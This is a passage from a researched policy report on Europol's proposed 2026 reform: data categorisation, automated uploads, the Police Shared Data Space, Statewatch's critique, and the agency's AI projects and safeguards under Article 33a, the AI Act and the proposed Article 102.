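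Under the 2026 proposal, Europol could keep analysing the dentist's data without a link to the Belgian case, if it considered them relevant and necessary. The analysis would have to be part of a defined project, but a project can cover a whole subject such as cocaine. Europol could also reuse the data in another project if this was necessary and compatible with that project's rules. It would have to delete the data once the purpose was fulfilled, but a project on cocaine, unlike a prosecution, has no natural end.

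She would still have some protection. Belgium could restrict the use of the data it sent, and the proposal's general rules on storage periods would apply. Europol also could not enter her in its new cross-checking service, which Article 37 limits to suspects, convicts, likely criminals and objects linked to crime.

### Automated uploads and the Police Shared Data Space

For national police, the biggest change would be to that cross-checking service. Article 38 would require them to upload data "systematically and without undue delay" if the data concerned a crime within Europol's remit and were relevant to cross-border cooperation or pointed to a possible link abroad. Each country would need "data loaders", software that automatically copies records from national case files to Europol. The service would compare every new record with those already there and send an alert if it found a match.

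Police would also have to search the service whenever they investigated such a crime and had reason to think it crossed borders. Europol would not see what they searched for or what they found. Police could withhold data to protect essential security interests, an ongoing investigation, someone's safety or national security intelligence.

The targets in the Commission's financial statement go further than Article 38. One is for police to share information on "all individuals convicted of a criminal offense" during the year. The Commission would measure this by comparing uploads with the total number of convictions. Most convictions are for purely local offences that Article 38 does not cover, so police forces that tried to meet this target would have to send Europol far more data than the law required.

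The Police Shared Data Space, set out in Articles 42 to 45, would be an online workspace for joint investigations. A member state could open a case, invite others, upload data and use Europol's analysis tools. The workspace would also have chat, video calls and shared documents. Europol would have access to every case, and could suggest opening one but not require it. A non-EU country could join a particular case if Europol thought its involvement relevant and an agreement on exchanging personal data was in force. This is stricter than the 2022 rule on transfers, which can allow them on the basis of Europol's own assessment of a country.

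The proposal would weaken prior consultation again. At present, Europol has to send the EDPS a request before it starts urgent processing. According to the Commission's summary of Article 108, Europol could begin certain urgent processing after only notifying the EDPS, and submit the consultation later. It would have to show "urgent operational necessity" and involve its data protection officer.

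Parliamentary reporting would continue but could become less useful. Europol now tells the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group each year how often it needed uncategorised data to support a specific investigation. The 2026 proposal would remove the reference to a specific investigation. If analysts used such data routinely, it would be hard to know what to count as one case.

### Statewatch's reading of the proposal

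Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), by Romain Lanneau, describes all this as a way for Europol to evade safeguards. Lanneau writes that the proposal calls those safeguards "administrative burdens", but the explanatory memorandum uses that phrase for the work of sending data by hand. The Commission does, however, describe the categorisation rules as "unnecessary complexity" and the consultation procedures as a source of delay, so Lanneau is broadly right.

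His account of the current law is less reliable. He writes that Europol may store data only by category and "only in relation to existing investigations", and may not "indiscriminately collect data and filter it afterwards in its system". Four years earlier, Kilpatrick and Jones had reported that the 2022 amendments "legalised" sending large datasets to Europol for sorting. (Their footnote cites Article 18a, but the sorting power is in Article 18(6a).)

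The two statements can be partly reconciled. Europol has to keep unsorted data apart from its other data, so it arguably does not filter them in its main operational system. Lanneau also cites the EDPS's view that Europol needs "indications" of relevance before it searches for and stores personal data. He is right if he only means that Europol may not gather data at random in the hope of finding something.

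But he goes further. Article 18(6a) allows Europol to take in a dataset and filter it afterwards, and the preamble to the 2022 amendments specifically covers data that nobody sent for a particular investigation. The article also applies to material Europol itself has gathered from the public internet. The two statements conflict, and the 2022 report describes the law more accurately.

The mistake also leads readers to focus on the wrong part of the proposal. Lanneau warns that Europol could go "fishing for data" on people with no link to an investigation, to decide whether the data are relevant. Europol can already receive such data and spend months or years sorting them. The proposal would make a more serious change by letting Europol go on to analyse people who fit no category, with no investigation behind the analysis and no fixed deadline for sorting the data.

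### What member states want

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, wants Europol to be a "truly operational police agency". Statewatch objects that the EU treaties give Europol the role of helping national forces cooperate. The Commission replies that Europol would still have no coercive powers. But the proposal would put Europol staff in an office inside every member state's national unit, where they would answer to both Europol and the national authorities.

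European police chiefs told the Commission that they wanted a stronger Europol. Governments have been more cautious where their own control is at stake, and the Commission held early talks with them partly to find the "political boundaries" of the reform. Several participants in the wider consultation thought it politically sensitive to give Europol more powers over "hybrid threats", such as sabotage directed by a foreign state. The proposal covers such threats only where they involve a crime within Europol's remit.

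National police are also slow to share information. According to the Commission, only five member states send Europol information in more than half of the new cases where its databases produce a match. The cause may be reluctance, or old software and too few staff. The Commission seems to have both explanations in mind, since it proposes a legal duty to upload information as well as software to do it. It expects the whole reform to cost member states about €590 million over seven years.

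Before the 2026 proposal, the Parliament and the Council adopted a smaller reform in 2025, Regulation (EU) 2025/2611, which established a European Centre Against Migrant Smuggling at Europol. The Commission now treats that centre as a model for others, but considers that the reform did not solve Europol's wider problems.

The Commission adopted the 2026 proposal on 24 June and sent it to the Council the next day. It cannot become law until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, and the draft leaves the date of application blank. Even after that, national police would not have to use the data loaders until the Commission had adopted technical rules and set a starting date.

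## What artificial intelligence has Europol built or planned?

Since 2020, Europol has been trying to use machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) on data its analysts cannot get through by hand. Much of this work now runs through its Innovation Lab. The Lab and the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security both date back to December 2019, when EU interior ministers approved a plan for "a joint innovation lab within Europol". Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, a chapter of a 2025 report on police and border AI, explains how the two are related.

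The Lab is a Europol unit that looks for promising technology, tests it and helps turn it into tools for police. National forces steer the Lab through the European Clearing Board, which the heads of Europol's national units agreed to set up in 2020. The Board can open a "core group", in which several countries develop one tool together.

The Hub is a network of 12 EU bodies, including the border agency Frontex and eu-LISA, which runs the EU's large migration and police databases. It covers borders, customs and asylum as well as policing. The Lab hosts the Hub but matters much more for Europol's own tools. The Hub held its first official meeting in January 2021 and started a working group on AI in 2024, but its members do not seem to have given it the staff and money it keeps asking for.

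### The EncroChat models

Europol's first real experiment with machine learning came out of a police hack. In 2020 and 2021, European police got into EncroChat, SKY ECC and ANOM, three encrypted phone services used by criminals. Europol's job was to pass the messages between national authorities, but it also kept copies of more than 60 million messages from EncroChat and 27 million from ANOM. Solomon's *Hungry for data* (2025), an investigation with Computer Weekly and the German outlet Netzpolitik, reports that by late 2020 Europol planned to train seven models on the EncroChat messages to flag suspicious conversations.

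Europol has a strong case for doing this. Someone who spent five seconds on each EncroChat message and worked 1,600 hours a year would need about 52 years to read them all. A team of 50 could finish in about a year, but police would need to see a message about a planned killing much sooner.

Europol stopped the project in February 2021, after the EDPS signalled that it would have to monitor the work more closely. Ten EDPS inspectors visited that September, and their report followed in December 2022. They found that Europol had kept almost no records during the training of how it monitored the process. The documents Europol gave the inspectors "were drafted after the development stopped" and only partly matched what the developers had done. Europol had also failed to consider bias and statistical accuracy.

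Europol never used the models in operations, so they did not lead police to anyone. Its analysts thought there was little risk of an algorithm wrongly implicating someone. They may have been right, but could not show it without measuring the models' error rate. Solomon suggests that Europol dropped the project to avoid scrutiny. The timing is consistent with that, but Europol also had no explicit legal power to develop AI then, which would have been a good reason to stop.

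### Article 33a

The 2022 amendments gave Europol the power to run research projects for "the development, training, testing and validation of algorithms" (European Union, 2022). Article 33a sets the conditions for using personal data in those projects.

The data must be "strictly required" for the project. Europol may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and has extra safeguards. The article does not specify whose data Europol may use or mention the Annex II categories. A project could therefore train a model on messages from victims, witnesses or people with no known link to a crime.

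Before a project starts, Europol has to take several steps:

1. It describes the project's purpose, the data and why it needs them, and assesses the risks to the people concerned, including bias in the training data and in the results.
2. The executive director authorises the project after consulting the data protection officer and the fundamental rights officer.
3. Europol informs the EDPS, and informs or consults its Management Board.

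Europol then copies the data into a separate, protected environment that only authorised staff from Europol, national police or certain EU agencies can enter. Nobody may send the data elsewhere or use the work to make decisions about the people in the data. Europol must erase the data when the project ends or the storage period runs out, and keep logs for two more years to verify the results. It must also document how it trained and tested each algorithm. EDPS inspectors had found this documentation missing in 2021.

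Under the European Union's text, Europol needs the supplier's consent to use data for research, but not the consent of the people the data is about. The supplier can withdraw its consent at any time. Statewatch's statement that suppliers need not give explicit permission is therefore only partly right, though a police force can consent in advance and "in general terms". Europol then need not ask about each project, so the force may never learn that its murder files are being used to train a voice recognition model.

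Europol was slow to use these powers. The EDPS visited in January 2024 to find out how Europol was applying Article 33a, and planned to assess the policy once Europol notified the EDPS of a first project. Europol promised to send its policies and project plans. It had sent neither by October, according to Statewatch, and the EDPS wrote to ask whether research had already begun.

In February 2025, Catherine De Bolle told lawmakers that Europol had sent the EDPS ten data protection impact assessments, seven for models already in development and three for new ones. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) identifies the first project under the new rules as an audio denoising tool, which removes background noise from recordings.

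### The sandbox and the pipeline

Statewatch obtained a Europol document from February 2023 that lists the kinds of technology the agency wants to research. For images, these include face recognition, finding out where a photograph was taken, and detecting deepfakes. For sound, they include identifying people by their voice and estimating their age and gender. The list also includes stylometry, which tries to identify an author from their writing style. Statewatch puts the total at almost three dozen, although its own table has 24. Solomon reports 25 potential models in a binding internal roadmap from the same year, which may well be the same list.

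The environment for this work is a "sandbox" called ODIN (Operational Data for Innovation), which Europol planned in two parts. The first would be a simple version without personal data, so that staff could start quickly. In the second, staff could test a tool on "a live, operational dataset containing personal data". Only Europol staff would have access to either part.

The sandbox is one part of a longer "pipeline". Staff at Europol, the Hub or the Clearing Board would look for promising tools, for example in EU-funded research. Europol would select some, test them in the sandbox and put those that passed its checks into use. It could distribute them through the existing Europol Tool Repository, from which national police can download software. In September 2023 the repository held 24 tools and had more than 1,500 users.

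The Lab set out its plans that month in a paper that Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* cites as "Progress Report and Strategic Priorities 2024-2026". Developing the pipeline was one of the priorities, so it was not yet complete. Europol described the sandbox as "a precondition and enabler" for many other projects. The Commission's staff document of December 2025 identifies ODIN as Europol's sandbox and includes a table of its development costs, which suggests that Europol had built at least part of it.

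Statewatch's full report, *Automating Authority*, says it contains "no smoking guns", which is a fair description of its evidence on Europol. The documents show what the agency wanted to build and how it organised the work, but a list of research topics is little evidence of what police are using.

### Child abuse material

EU-CARES, the system that handles the most cases, began operating in October 2023. US internet companies must report suspected child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, which sends Europol the reports that are connected to the EU. EU-CARES downloads each file, checks it against Europol's databases and sends the results to national police, often within minutes.

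By February 2025, EU-CARES had processed more than 780,000 reports, or roughly 1,500 a day. Analysts used to do this work by hand and had a backlog they could not clear. Solomon calls EU-CARES Europol's first automated model to go fully operational. From the description, though, it mainly moves and matches files, which does not require machine learning.

Automation can still harm innocent people, for example if someone stole their account and used it to share illegal images. The EDPS warned that such errors could have "severe consequences" and told Europol to strengthen its safeguards. Europol agreed to mark doubtful data as "unconfirmed", add alerts for anomalies and get better at removing reports that NCMEC withdraws.

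Nobody has published an error rate for EU-CARES. German federal police, who get their reports directly from NCMEC, found that 48.3% of the 205,728 they received in 2024 had no investigative value. That figure measures the quality of the incoming reports, not of Europol's system, but forwarding reports faster does not improve their quality. Europol lets national police decide which reports are valid.

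Europol also wanted to build a classifier, a model that would recognise abuse in images and videos by itself. This was the top priority of its AI programme by the summer of 2023. In a paper on the plan, the fundamental rights officer acknowledged that the tool might work better for some races or genders than others, but wrote only four lines on the problem, advising "balanced" data. Europol later gave the plan a lower priority.

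In the meantime, Europol had asked Thorn for access to confidential technical material. Thorn is a US nonprofit that makes such classifiers and lobbied for an EU law that would create demand for them. Europol says it has not bought any such software from Thorn or considered using any of its models. The emails that Solomon obtained do not contradict this, but they show that Thorn learned more about Europol's AI plans than any other outside organisation is known to have, while the public got heavily redacted documents.

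### Facial recognition

By mid-2020, Europol had a facial recognition system called FACE that could search about a million images. In October 2024, Europol signed a contract with the Japanese company NEC for another system, NeoFace Watch, to replace or complement FACE.

The EDPS warned that the new system might be less accurate for children, and Europol decided to exclude those under 12. To justify its choice of system, Europol had cited two studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One did not test images from the internet or surveillance cameras, where many of Europol's images would come from. A related evaluation found error rates of up to 38% for NEC's algorithm on photographs taken in poor light. NEC says its product came first in the institute's latest tests, and that a British laboratory found no false identifications in typical live use. These results are compatible,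 because a system can do very well on good photographs and badly on dark ones, so Europol would need to know how this one performs on the images Europol would use.

In November 2024 the fundamental rights officer warned that false matches could harm the right to a fair trial, but cleared the system and advised Europol to disclose any use of it. The officer's opinions are not binding, and in one of them the officer admits that "no tools exist for the fundamental rights assessment" of AI systems.

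| Tool | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| EncroChat models | Stopped in February 2021, never used in operations |
| FACE | In use by mid-2020 |
| Europol Tool Repository | In use, with 24 tools in September 2023 |
| EU-CARES | In use since October 2023 |
| Child abuse classifier | Planned in 2023, later put on the back burner |
| NeoFace Watch | Bought in October 2024, cleared for use that November |
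| ODIN sandbox | Planned in 2023, development costs reported in December 2025 |
| Audio denoising tool | First research project under Article 33a |
| Voice identification, stylometry and similar | On the 2023 list of research topics |

Members of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group asked Europol for a detailed report on its AI programme. Europol sent them four pages about its internal checks, with nothing of substance on the AI systems.

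### The AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools. Article 111 gives AI components of certain large EU databases until 31 December 2030 to comply if they enter service before August 2027. Statewatch calls this "a total exemption from the law until 2030", but it is not total, because the Act's outright bans, for example on some kinds of predictive policing, still apply to those components.

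The Act lists the databases concerned: the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System, the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac, the border Entry/Exit System, the travel authorisation system ETIAS, a register of non-EU citizens' convictions, and the framework that links them. Europol can search several of these, but none of its own systems is on the list, so this exemption does not cover NeoFace Watch or anything developed in the sandbox.

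As adopted in 2024, the AI Act also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to police uses. Europol therefore has more time to put tools into service before the rules start, and the tools it already has may not need to comply until 2030.

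Police lobbied hard for exceptions in the Act. The Clearing Board's group on AI met at least 19 times while the EU was negotiating the Act, which was on the agenda at all but one of those meetings. According to an internal Hub document, the group "triggered important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to the duty to publish which AI systems police use. Statewatch rightly says this cannot be confirmed from the documents. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their success, but the final Act does keep the registration of police systems out of public view.

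### AI research under the 2026 proposal

The European Commission's 2026 proposal would give Europol a much larger role in technology. Under Article 59, Europol would build and run AI tools, forensic systems and decryption capabilities, on its own initiative or when at least three member states asked. It would first have to check whether a suitable tool already existed. The Commission argues that such technology is too expensive for each country to develop separately. This is plausible, especially for smaller countries.

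Article 102 would replace Article 33a and weaken several of its safeguards:

| | Article 33a, since 2022 | Article 102, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data must be | "strictly required" | "required" |
| Officers consulted before approval | Data protection and fundamental rights officers | None |
| Data protection impact assessment | For every project | For new types of project that Europol considers a significant risk |
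| EDPS informed beforehand | Of every project | Only of those riskier projects |
| Data after the project | Erased | Erased, or reused in projects with compatible aims |
| Supplier's consent | Required, can be general | Required, can be general |

The changes to impact assessments and notification worry me less for small projects like the audio tool, where a full assessment may be excessive.

Europol itself would decide which projects are risky. Its analysts saw little risk in the EncroChat models, but the EDPS then found that the analysts had not considered bias or accuracy. Under Article 102, a similar misjudgement could mean that the EDPS never learned of the project.

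Article 66 would also let Europol form innovation partnerships with technology firms and start-ups, and Article 61 would let it open its testing environment to companies that take part in its research. Article 102 would limit access to personal data in that environment to authorised staff of Europol, national police and EU agencies. Together, these articles seem to let companies into the environment without giving them access to the personal data. The final law should make this explicit, because the environment is meant for testing tools on such data.

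The Commission says it left this part of the reform out of its impact assessment because the assessment did not cover areas with broad support, including "capability and technology development". But legislators cannot judge from the support of police and governments how the changes would affect the people whose data Europol uses.

The proposal would also change how Europol takes part in EU-funded research. Europol used to join projects under the EU's research programme, now called Horizon Europe, many of them on machine learning for police. The 2022 amendments ended that and let it advise the Commission on research priorities instead. Article 58 would allow it to do both, if it kept the two roles separate and avoided conflicts of interest.

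Statewatch says this would give Europol access to funds such as Horizon Europe, which has a proposed budget of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034. That is possible, since Article 58 refers broadly to "relevant Union funding programmes". However, in its explanation, the Commission gives Europol only an advisory role in Horizon Europe and says the projects it could join are those of another fund, the European Competitiveness Fund. The €175 billion would also cover all of Horizon Europe, of which police technology is a small part, and the EU has not yet agreed its spending for those years.
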